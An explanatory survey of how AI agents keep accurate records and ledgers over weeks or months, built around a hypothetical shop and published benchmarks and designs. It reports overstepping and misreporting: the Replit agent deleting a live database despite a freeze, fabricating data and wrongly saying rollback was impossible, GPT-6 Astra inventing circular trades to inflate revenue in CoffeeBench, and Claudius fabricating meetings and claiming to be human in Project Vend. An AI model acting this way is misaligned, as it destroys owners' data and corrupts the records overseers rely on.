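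*Keep It InMind* (2026) tested whether memory systems retrieve a relevant fact when the user doesn't mention it. In the test, a user stated a fact, such as a tree-nut allergy, and 38 sessions on other subjects followed. When the user then asked for the fact directly, most systems answered almost perfectly, and one, A-Mem, scored 100%. When the user made a request that depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model in only 0.8% to 5.6% of runs with a small embedding model and 2.4% to 12% with a larger one. One system could state the nut allergy when asked but still recommended macarons, which contain almonds.

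An owner who tests the agent by asking for old prices would therefore get a misleadingly good impression. Ordinary code can avoid the problem by fetching all open credits and disputes for the supplier's number whenever the agent prepares a payment, whether or not the owner's wording resembles the entry. This doesn't work for facts without such a number, like a customer's allergy, unless somebody has stored them in a field that the software always checks.

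### When models guess

If the search finds nothing useful, the agent should admit it. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants, measures how often a system fails to do so:

hallucination rate = wrong answers given without a refusal / all wrong answers

The share of a system's errors that are specific wrong answers doesn't measure how many wrong answers it gives, so a poor system can score well on it. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested agents' stored memories and found that specific wrong answers made up 93.9% of the most accurate system's errors and 62.7% of the least accurate system's.

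As a hypothetical example, if the better system gets 90 of 100 questions right and the worse one gets 50, the better one would give about nine specific wrong answers and the worse one about 31. The owner is better off with the more accurate system, and *Ground Truth First* also finds that it made up the fewest answers in total. But when it is wrong, it almost never gives a warning. Some of these errors may come from outdated or similar records rather than invention.

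General-knowledge quizzes test what is in a model's weights, so their results can't predict how often an agent will invent a ledger entry. An agent with a memory store can see that its search came back empty, which is much better evidence of a gap than a sense of not knowing. In Zahn and Chana's test of facts lost in a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted every gap, but the questions were about invented compounds with code numbers, whose values nobody could sensibly guess. A mug price is easy to guess, and a model that has seen "around $5" in its notes may give $60 for the invoice without looking further.

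Putting the ledger itself into a model's weights is also not a good idea. Zahn and Chana tried this on a small scale with Titans, a design that stores new facts by adjusting a memory network. It memorized up to 50 facts perfectly but could reproduce at most 40% of them on request.

*REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people remember things, uses a stricter design. It instructs its model to answer only from the records it has retrieved. If they don't support an answer, it tells the user that the memory isn't available. The model itself judges whether the records are sufficient, and the paper acknowledges that this is a weaker guarantee than a fixed minimum search score, which wouldn't depend on the model.

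*REMORA* separately counts how often an agent refuses to answer when a record exists and how often it invents an answer when none does, because the two errors have different consequences. In a shop, a false refusal can cost as much as an invented answer. If the owner asks whether the shop has paid for delivery note 2231 and the agent's search misses the payment entry, the owner may pay the $57.60 twice. The agent should therefore report what it searched for and where. "No payment with delivery note number 2231 in the ledger" is useful after an exact lookup, provided the ledger is complete. After a similarity search, the agent can only report that none of the top results was relevant.

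### What an agent can notice about its own notes

If the stored entry is wrong, the agent can find it, quote it exactly and still mislead the owner. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such errors. The agent in the study has one tool for writing its plan and confirmed facts into a set of notes, and another that clears the conversation and restarts the agent with its instructions, the original question and the notes. The researchers took runs that had been going well on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and altered the notes at different points.

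| What they altered | Evidence still in the context | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, just after the agent wrote it | None gathered yet | Followed the false plan to the end |
| A fact, several steps after the agent confirmed it | The search results that supported it | Often noticed, but not always |
| A fact from before a reset | None | Never recovered |

This was a qualitative study without counts, so "often" and "never" may rest on only a few runs. But the pattern has a simple explanation. Suppose an error changes the March price in the agent's notes from $4.80 to $4.08. While the delivery note is in the context, the agent can compare the two prices. After a reset it has only $4.08 and can judge only whether that price is plausible, which it is. Asking the model whether it is sure makes it read the same number again, and a second model with the same notes would do no better.

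Other details in the notes sometimes help the agent catch an error. If the notes also give the invoice total of $57.60, the agent can calculate that 12 mugs at $4.08 would cost $48.96 and notice the conflict. It usually couldn't catch a wrong date or supplier number this way.

After a reset, the agent tested by Zhu and colleagues could still have used web search to look up a fact again, but it had no reason to doubt its note. Their claim that errors from before a reset are undetectable in principle is therefore too strong. They propose attaching to each fact a pointer to its evidence, so that the agent can return to the source after a reset. OpenAI takes a similar approach in its coding agent, Codex, where GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows for details the notes left out.

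Access to the source only helps if the agent uses it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before compaction, task scores didn't improve. At the invented rate of about 60 compactions a year, most of what the shop's agent has in its notes by June predates the latest compaction. The harness therefore shouldn't wait for the agent to suspect an error. It can require the agent to open the delivery note before every payment, even if the amount in its notes looks right.

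## Keeping a running account for weeks or months

The shop's owner needs entries and also totals, such as the cash in the till, the mugs on the shelf and the amount owed to supplier 0417. If an agent works out each new total from the previous one, a single mistake carries over into every later total.

Suppose the till holds $412.60 and the agent records a cash payment of $57.60. The new balance should be $355.00. An agent that subtracts incorrectly might write $345.00, which is an arithmetic error. An agent that misremembers the old balance as $421.60 makes a memory error, and will write $364.00 even if it subtracts correctly. A calculator prevents the arithmetic error but not the memory error, because it starts from whatever balance the agent enters.

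The final figure alone rarely shows which kind of error occurred. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders. If the ledger is wrong at the end, the agent may have looked up the wrong terms, miscalculated an adjustment, dropped an invoice, or slipped by one line and applied every later decision to the wrong record. To tell these errors apart, researchers need tasks where they know the right value at every step.

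### A sum that never stops

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task in which a model keeps a running sum. The model receives a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to the sum and reports the result. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

They begin with some simple mathematics. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it gets through t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon length:

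H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table applies the formula to the shop's 50 entries a day, with s at 50%.

| Accuracy per entry | Entries before an error becomes as likely as not | Time at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | A day and a half |
| 99.9% | 693 | Two weeks |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | Four and a half months |

Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain in a short test, but it makes the error-free run ten times as long. To have a 50% chance of a year without errors, the agent could make only about one error in 26,000 entries.

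Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Fifteen turns is about a third of a day's entries at the shop.

The models stayed close to perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two given numbers. When they received each number directly and added it to their own running sum, accuracy slowly fell. It fell fastest in the full task, which combined the lookup with the running sum. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else.

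Reasoning before answering helped a lot. Another test gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Nobody seems to have published results on the same test for 2026 models, which would probably do much better.

### Earlier errors and later ones

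The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a run, but in the experiment it declined, partly because the contexts grew longer. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted only new mistakes, so an answer was correct if it followed from the total the model had last reported, even if that total was wrong.

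Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also found that errors were more likely right after another error.

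When the Qwen3 models could reason before answering, they stopped self-conditioning, or making more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. Telling a model to recheck its previous total was less reliable, because the rechecking filled the context window and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Removing older turns from the context worked better. This approach suits a running sum, which depends only on the last total, but a bookkeeper also has to remember which invoices are still open.

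A model can also carry a wrong number forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this by having Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, keep a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a counter that went up by one, copy a code, add two numbers, and report whether the code had appeared before. Serval scored each part separately.

| Part of the answer | Ordinary run | With irrelevant text before every record |
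|---|---|---|
| Counter | No errors in 8,000 lines | Wrong in 5,072 of 8,000 lines |
| Code and sum | Wrong in 0.8% of cases | Wrong in 0.6% of cases |

The added text disrupted the counter in all 20 runs, even though it made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100. The model's addition was no less accurate than before, within the limits of chance, so a distraction can corrupt a model's running count without impairing its arithmetic.

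In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter once, in the model's own previous answer. The model carried the extra 10 forward in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When software put the true count in front of each message, the model returned to the right value within two steps in all 20 runs. At the shop, a stock count that is 10 too high would stay that way through every later sale unless something outside the conversation supplied the real number.

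The model also got worse at recognizing duplicates as the ledger grew. It wrongly reported a new code as a repeat once in 3,860 cases during the first 200 records, and 39 times in 3,740 cases during the rest. It missed a quarter of the real repeats when the original was 150 records back. A shop agent that relied on its context like this could refuse a genuine delivery or pay twice for another. But this was a small model, and a larger one that reasons would probably make fewer such mistakes.

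### Carrying numbers through tool calls

A harder test is closer to how agents work. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through a chain of 196 tool calls. The tools did all the arithmetic exactly. The model only had to pass four large numbers from each call to the next in the right order, but a single mistake would make the fingerprint wrong.

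With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint (62%) got it right. If errors were independent, that rate would mean about one slip in 400 calls, or one every eight days at the shop. The paper describes this as a positive result, and it does show that a fairly small model can carry exact values much further than many researchers expected. Another 71 runs with the same provider never produced a fingerprint. Researchers aborted some of these during development, so they can't all count as failures, but the 62% leaves out many runs in which the model looped or gave up early.

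When the software tools were exact, every wrong result came from the model passing on a wrong number or leaving out steps. Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which did the arithmetic. Taking the majority of three answers for each calculation removed most of the arithmetic errors. The vast majority of the remaining failures came from the model that carried the numbers, and correcting all the arithmetic didn't fix a run in which that model had made a mistake.

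The model also needed to see its earlier reasoning, and its success collapsed without it. Putting the same text into the model's visible replies instead didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. This result is hard to reconcile with Sinha and colleagues' finding that their reasoning models did well without seeing their earlier reasoning. The models and tasks differed, so a developer would have to test which arrangement suits a particular agent.

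*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data analyses in which the user kept changing the assumptions. Accuracy dropped by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. The agents were best at setting up an analysis, worse at revising it, and worst at returning to an earlier version. The shop owner makes this last kind of request when asking the agent to undo Tuesday's price change and recalculate the week.

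### Simulated vending machines

Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, had models run a simulated vending machine business in *Vending-Bench*. Each agent has to deal with the results of its own bookkeeping. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day, emails suppliers, sets prices and restocks the machine. It sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in three kinds of memory store. Each model did five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

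The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. The model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In its shortest run, it assumed orders had arrived before they did, then told a helper to stock the machine with goods it didn't have yet. It also misremembered the rule for going bankrupt, announced that it had closed the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account.

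The problem began with a false stock record. The agent noticed something was wrong but blamed a system failure. Missing controls explain little of this, because the software sent an email when goods arrived and the agent had a tool for checking its actual stock. A stricter tool could still have blocked the agent from loading goods that hadn't arrived and given the reason.

More memory might not have helped, since Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the context window filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of sales and stock every day but never read any of them back. Even in its most profitable run, it sometimes ordered products it already had in storage. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for a related failure that better search can't fix, in which the agent acts on an old value even though the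 current one is in its context.

Later models earn far more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which runs for a simulated year and adds problems such as dishonest suppliers and delays. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version with competing machines. The two versions have different rules, so the amounts don't measure progress directly, though a model that kept losing track of its stock could hardly trade profitably for a year.

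These results provide little evidence of how accurately agents keep records. *AutoVend* (2026) lists the many business simulations that followed Vending-Bench and notes that they score agents mainly on how much money the agents make. An agent could misstate its stock every week and still turn a profit if its margins were high enough.

Profit targets can give an agent a reason to distort the books. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. The two top earners were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under pressure to meet targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated revenue or net income, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. This distortion isn't a memory error, because a ledger could list every circular trade with the right date and amount and its total would still mislead readers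 about how much coffee the business had sold.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a test of the same idea with real goods, in a small shop that Andon Labs helped to run in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop's full history didn't fit in Claudius's context window, so the agent kept notes on balances and expected cash flow.

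For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had hallucinated. Anthropic doesn't report who noticed or whether any payments were misdirected. The setup made this error possible by letting the model type payment details from memory instead of supplying them in a fixed field or a ready-made payment link.

Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, mainly because it quoted prices without doing any research, rather than because it had lost a record. Buying a large batch of cubes and selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

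On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius became hostile and threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to be a human and said it would deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. On 1 April, its internal notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, the team had told Claudius that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke.

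The note is worse than a false remark in a chat, because the agent could read it months later as part of its own history. The staff knew the story was false because they were there. In a shop where the agent made most entries alone, it might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic still doesn't know what caused the episode. Software could require every note about a meeting to link to a calendar entry or message, though it can't stop a model from inventing a meeting.

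### What better tools changed

The second phase used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent, Claudius, also got a customer database for tracking orders, suppliers and deliveries. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item. Claudius could create payment links to collect money before ordering, but a human still had to approve its purchases.

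Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. The model, the instructions and the tools all changed during the same period, so the profits don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic doesn't report the number of false entries before and after these changes, so the evidence for better records is indirect.

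A second agent, the shop's "CEO", was less useful. It reduced discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic observes that it shared many of the same blind spots. Another copy of the same agent may therefore be a poor choice for checking an agent's books.

In one message, the CEO reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 remaining. The remainder should have been $12,350.80, a discrepancy that Anthropic doesn't mention. The CEO may have made an arithmetic error, or it may have made a memory error by using revenue totals from two different times, between which the total had changed by $63.55. The message alone doesn't show which. The discrepancy was harmless in a pep talk, but in a supplier's account it would lead to a wrong payment.

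Claudius also remained easy to mislead. During a vote on the CEO's name, one employee said their whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed this without evidence. It later announced that an employee named Mihir had become the actual CEO, and the people running the experiment had to step in. A model that writes down whatever a confident customer tells it can produce a false record without forgetting anything. A simple ballot form that counted each voter once would have prevented the false tally.

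### A year of company accounts

AccountingBench is the closest published test to real bookkeeping. Penrose built it in 2025 using a year of financial data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Models had to close the books every month, which involves classifying each transaction and making the accounts agree with outside records such as bank statements. Penrose compared the results with a certified accountant's.

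The strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Penrose's report as quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Penrose describes the errors as compounding, but the two percentages alone don't prove that. A new 1% error each month, always in the same direction, would add up to 12% in a year without compounding. But 1% was the upper end for the first month, so the actual growth may have been much steeper.

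The way the errors arose supports Penrose's description better. Models put some transactions in the wrong category and entered others before they had understood the source data. Once the books contained mistakes, the models struggled to correct them, became confused and gave up, which led to more mistakes. These are mostly errors of judgment and record keeping rather than arithmetic.

The accountant's version exposed the errors, but a real business doesn't have a second, correct set of books. It would depend on reconciliation, comparing the ledger with a bank statement and explaining every difference. An agent that can't find the cause of an $18 difference can make the balances match by adding a false $18 entry, which bookkeepers call a plug.

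*FinBalance* (2026) distinguishes bad entries from mistakes in adding them up. Models turn invoices and other documents into journal entries and report a balance sheet. Software then replays the same entries through an exact ledger to calculate a second balance sheet. If the calculated version is right and the model's is wrong, the model recorded the entries correctly but added them up incorrectly. If the calculated version is wrong, at least one entry is bad. FinBalance found large gaps between the balance sheets that models reported and those calculated from their entries, so using software to calculate the totals would remove the errors in adding up. However, the documents are synthetic, and the test doesn't run for months.

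Penrose sells accounting software and may benefit from results that make general-purpose models look unreliable. Most of the newer tests have the same weakness. Mercor built one with Ramp, which sells finance software. *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that the top model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of experts' criteria on 160 accounting tasks, and that models rarely succeeded consistently. Another vendor, DualEntry, reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* that no model scored above 85% on its test. *Finch* used 172 workflows drawn from real company emails and spreadsheets, and GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4%.

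In all of these tests, models still make many mistakes in accounting tasks. None of the tests repeats Penrose's year of monthly closings, so they can't show whether current models still drift as far from the correct balances as the models Penrose tested did.

Public Accountant cites a study by researchers at Stanford and MIT in which accountants who used AI tools and checked the results closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, with 12% more detail in the ledger and no loss of quality. People remained responsible for the books, so the study doesn't show what would happen if an agent worked alone.

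### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day of the trial, he found that the agent had deleted a live database even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent acknowledged an instruction to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and put the loss at records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

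Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up the deletion by fabricating reports and user data, according to SFist (2025). When he asked about restoring the database, the agent said a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data himself. An owner who believed the agent could have given up on records that still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The details are less certain, because both the count of lost records and the explanation that the agent had "panicked" came from the agent itself. A model can give a plausible account of its motives without reliably knowing what caused its behavior. The published accounts also don't establish whether the agent had lost track of the freeze or still had the instruction in its context and broke it anyway. In the email case, the deletions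 reportedly began after compaction, which suggests that the instruction had been lost.

The model was at fault for breaking the freeze and for the false statements that followed. But the agent could delete the database only because Replit had given it access to live data during development. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that researchers often find it hard to separate a model's reliability from that of the software around it, but here the missing control is unusually clear. Replit afterwards began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and added a planning-only mode for the agent.

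With separate databases, the same command would have destroyed only test data, regardless of what the model remembered. But the agent could still have invented users and given wrong advice about the rollback. Lemkin needed records that the agent hadn't written to catch those errors.

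## Leaving storage to software and judgment to the model

Many of the errors described so far happened while a model was doing something that ordinary software does reliably, such as copying old lines, adding up a total, or keeping a value until somebody changes it. But ordinary software can't work out that "0417 came by with twenty more of the blue ones" is about mugs. Several research groups therefore propose having the model interpret messages and suggest changes, while software stores the records, checks each change and does the arithmetic.

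### Four kinds of information

The design starts by sorting the shop's information according to how exactly the agent has to preserve it.

| Kind | Example | Where the shop keeps it | Who may reword it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact record | 20 blue mugs at $4.95 from supplier 0417 | A database with a field for each value | Nobody |
| Standing instruction | "Don't pay any supplier until I confirm" | A pinned list in the owner's own words | Only the owner |
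| Lesson | Supplier 0417 tends to raise prices in spring | A notes file that cites delivery notes | The model, working from the original records |
| Gist | The owner likes short reports | A summary | The model |

The raw log underlies all four. The harness writes it automatically, so it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment of what matters. If the agent puts something in the wrong group or leaves it out of a summary, the log still contains the original words.

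Some statements belong in two places. "Never pay 0417 more than $500 at once" is a standing instruction that contains an exact value, so the owner should also enter the $500 as a limit in the payment tool.

### One delivery, from the email to the balance

On 9 June supplier 0417 delivers more blue mugs and emails delivery note 2318, which lists 20 mugs at $4.95 each and a total of $99.00. The harness saves the email in the raw log with its hash, or fingerprint, so the owner can later confirm that the saved copy matches what the agent read.

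The model fills in a form instead of writing to the ledger. Programmers call this form a typed change because it states the kind of change and has a separate field for each value.

| Field | The model's first proposal |
|---|---|
| Kind of change | Delivery |
| Supplier | 0417 |
| Delivery note | 2318 |
| Date | 9 June |
| Product | Blue mugs |
| Quantity | 20 |
| Unit price | $4.59 |
| Source | Supplier's email of 9 June |
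| Latest ledger entry the model has seen | 5 |

The model has swapped two digits in the price. Its proposal goes to a write gate, which is code that checks a change before the database stores it. The gate compares the proposal with three things:

1. **The schema**, which lists the required fields and the values each may contain. Nothing is missing, the quantity is a positive whole number, and the shop has a supplier 0417, so the proposal passes.
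2. **The source.** The email doesn't contain the figure $4.59, and 20 × $4.59 is $91.80 instead of $99.00, so the proposal fails.
3. **The current version of the ledger.** Entry 5 is still the latest, and no entry has delivery note 2318, so the proposal passes.

The gate stores nothing and notifies the model that the unit price isn't in the source. The model rereads the email and proposes $4.95, which passes all three checks.

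The schema keeps out partial entries such as "0417 delivered mugs". The source check catches miscopied and invented values. It would have stopped the made-up 30-day payment terms in March, provided the gate didn't accept the agent's own messages as a source. The version check prevents lost updates and duplicate entries.

The database then stores the delivery as a transaction, a group of writes that either all succeed or all fail, so a crash can't leave the shop with 20 more mugs in stock and no record of the debt. The entry goes into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. Correcting a mistake means adding another entry, which prevents silent overwrites. *ESAA* (2026), a design for programming agents, uses the standard name for this approach, event sourcing. The log holds every change as a permanent event, and code works out the current state from those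 events.

Bookkeepers have a further safeguard called double entry. Every event affects at least two accounts, and the amounts must add up to zero. Here are the shop's dealings with supplier 0417, excluding sales. A minus sign in the last column means the shop owes money.

| Entry | Event | Stock | Cash | Supplier 0417 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, delivery | +57.60 | | −57.60 |
| 2 | 17 March, payment | | −57.60 | +57.60 |
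| 3 | 7 April, delivery | +61.20 | | −61.20 |
| 4 | 10 April, payment | | −61.20 | +61.20 |
| 5 | 20 April, price correction | −1.80 | | +1.80 |
| 6 | 9 June, delivery | +99.00 | | −99.00 |
| | Total | +216.00 | −118.80 | −97.20 |

Code adds up the columns to get the shop's debt of $97.20, so no model has to calculate or remember it. The total includes the $1.80 overcharge from April, although nobody mentioned April when the June delivery arrived. Double entry catches half-recorded events, such as a delivery added to the stock but not to the debt. It wouldn't catch a wrong amount, like $91.80, entered in both columns.

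Hashes can protect the log as well as the source documents. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, and someone alters the entry for the March delivery, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

The agent reads the ledger through views, which are tables that code computes from the log and the agent can't edit. One view might list current prices and another unpaid invoices. *L3M* (2026), a harness that works this way, lets only one process write to the log and recomputes what the model sees from the log's contents. The model's restatement of an entry therefore never replaces the entry itself, which rules out paraphrase drift in the ledger. The model could still misquote a balance, but the harness can insert the $97.20 into a payment itself. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) also saves the model's responses, so software can replay a whole past run without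 calling the model again, which might produce a different answer.

None of these checks catches an omission, because the gate checks only what the model proposes. For written documents, the harness can open a task whenever a delivery note arrives and close it only when the ledger has an entry with that note's number. This doesn't work for a delivery the owner mentions in passing, because there is no number to match.

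### How five published designs divide the work

Zahn and Chana's Knowledge Objects handle storage and lookup with the hashed keys described earlier. Each object takes about 100 bytes, and having a model extract objects from conversation costs $0.36 per 1,000 objects. Even if each of the shop's entries became six objects, a year of entries would take only about 11 megabytes and cost about $39. Lookup worked well in the tests, but it returns a wrong value stored under the right key as reliably as a correct one. The largest tests started from facts already in structured form, so they provide little evidence about extraction errors.

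*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a source check that needs no model. It accepts a value if the form is complete, the cited passage occurs in the source, and the passage contains every word of the value in the same order, possibly with other words in between. The researchers tested it on 60 values extracted from conversations and 179 versions that they had corrupted by inserting a negation, reordering words or substituting words from outside the source. The check accepted all 60 originals and rejected all 179 corrupted versions. A language model in the same role accepted 72 of the corrupted versions and rejected three originals.

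MemTxn also saves a snapshot of the entries before an update. In the hardest test, a fault damaged 16 of 64 entries at once, and the system restored the complete earlier state in all 272 runs. For two of the four kinds of fault, undoing a single entry failed in all 136 runs. The system doesn't detect faults itself, so another program has to trigger the recovery.

An entry can be in the ledger and still be too uncertain to justify a payment. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate system despite its similar name, therefore separates recording an entry from relying on it. A new entry starts as tentative. Software then checks that it has enough evidence, applies today, doesn't conflict with another value, and doesn't depend on anything already withdrawn. While the entry is tentative, the software blocks irreversible tools such as payments. If the supplier later withdraws delivery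 note 2318, the software follows recorded links to everything based on that note. It revokes dependent entries, marks summaries for rebuilding, and lists any payment already made as a problem it can't undo.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases, 60 with traps and 30 ordinary tasks, so a system couldn't do well by refusing everything. MemTX succeeded in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, and beat eight alternatives on four of the five models. On GPT-5.5 it scored 76% and the best alternative 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX was the only system that never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value with any model. However, Li and colleagues designed the cases around faults that MemTX addresses and rebuilt most of the competing systems themselves, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. MemTX did better with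 the small Qwen3-8B (96%) than with GPT-5.5, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily work better within a strict protocol.

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a system that links each value to the one it replaced. A new message can replace the current value, contest it or mark it as wrong, and a later message can withdraw a value or settle a dispute. The software deletes nothing. When supplier 0417 withdraws the $5.10 price without naming another, the software can follow the link back to $4.80 and reinstate it.

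Qin and Lu tested this with the small model Qwen3-4B on 140 cases in which someone moved household objects. After eight moves, the system gave the right location every time. The same model with a similarity search over the original messages was right 25% of the time. The search had found nearly all the relevant moves, but the model couldn't work out their order. When given only the relevant messages in the right order, it was right 94% of the time. A database query for one product, sorted by date, returns only the relevant records in order. In a test of mistaken updates that someone later withdrew, the system recovered the earlier value every time, but it never did so when Qin and Lu made it delete old values.

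The most ambitious proposal, *Confining Nondeterminism* (Kim and Ailamaki, 2026), is for agents that do research. The paper describes an agent that reports 94% accuracy for an experiment it never ran. In the proposed design, the model can edit only the project's plan, only ordinary software can carry out that plan, and a result enters the record only as the output of a program. A claim of 94% can therefore lead at most to a request to run the evaluation. The design also requires that the same inputs always give the same output, that nothing in the record is overwritten, and that a repeated request returns the saved result.

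Before each request, software gives the model a read-only view of the items the request depends on, instead of the whole conversation. The software can shorten an item, but the short version links to the full one. When an input changes, the software marks the results that used it as out of date. At the shop, if someone corrected the April mug price, the software would flag the April profit report but not the March one.

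| Design | What software controls | Live models in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Objects (Zahn and Chana) | Storage and lookup | Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet |
| MemTxn (Cui and colleagues) | Source check, choice of current value, recovery | Twelve model settings for answering questions, but the source check uses no model |
| MemTX (Li and colleagues) | When an entry can justify an action | Five models, including GPT-5.5 |
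| Memory of Memory (Qin and Lu) | How new values affect old ones | Qwen3-4B, with some checks on a larger model |
| Research agents as databases (Kim and Ailamaki) | Everything except editing the plan | None, since the paper presents only the design |

Good storage also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Cui and colleagues tested MemTxn on a benchmark where the latest statement is always correct, and MemTxn had the highest average score with all twelve model settings. With GPT-5.4, it scored 84 out of 100 on questions about one fact but only 15 on questions that required combining several.

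### Wrong values that pass the gate

Current models are better at following a required format than at filling it with correct values. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the required schema in about 98% of cases when extracting data from web pages. In the same study, people checked 100 model-written drafts that all met their schemas and changed 32% of the 858 values. Some of those changes may have concerned wording that wouldn't matter to a shop, but *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also found errors in values. The best value accuracy was 83% for text, 67% for images and 24% for audio. An owner who photographs delivery notes or reads them aloud should therefore expect more errors than one whose suppliers send text.

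Large forms are harder still. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which uses PDF documents, no frontier model produced a valid output for a financial form with 369 fields. In one subject area, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content test. A shop should use a short form for each kind of event instead of one long form for everything.

Checking values against the source catches many errors, but MemTxn's perfect score makes the check look safer than it is. Cui and colleagues corrupted the values in exactly the ways their rule detects. They inserted negations but didn't remove any. If the owner writes "Do not pay supplier 0417", the value "pay supplier 0417" would pass because it contains only words from the message, in the same order. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't establish whether the source is true or whether a value is in the right role, so a supplier's typing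 error or a misplaced price could also pass.

Li and colleagues found two gaps in their own system. In some cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording its source, so the software had no link to check. All nine systems failed every such case with every model.

The other gap involves retries. Suppose an agent tries to store the old $5.10 price just after another agent has corrected it to $4.95. MemTX rejects the write because the correction arrived first. If the agent submits the old price again in a new transaction, that transaction starts with the correction already in place, so the write no longer counts as late. MemTX then decides by the rank of the source and may accept $5.10. With three of the five models, none of the systems stopped any of these retries. A shop could reduce the risk by comparing the dates of the supplier's messages instead of the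 order in which agents submit them.

### Facts without a field or a fixed name

In Qin and Lu's tests, storage worked much better than deciding what to store and what to call it. On 78 questions about changed facts in long, natural conversations, their system answered 53% correctly from its stored values alone, compared with 69% for a plain search of the original messages. In one conversation, an amount rose from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the small model extracted neither figure.

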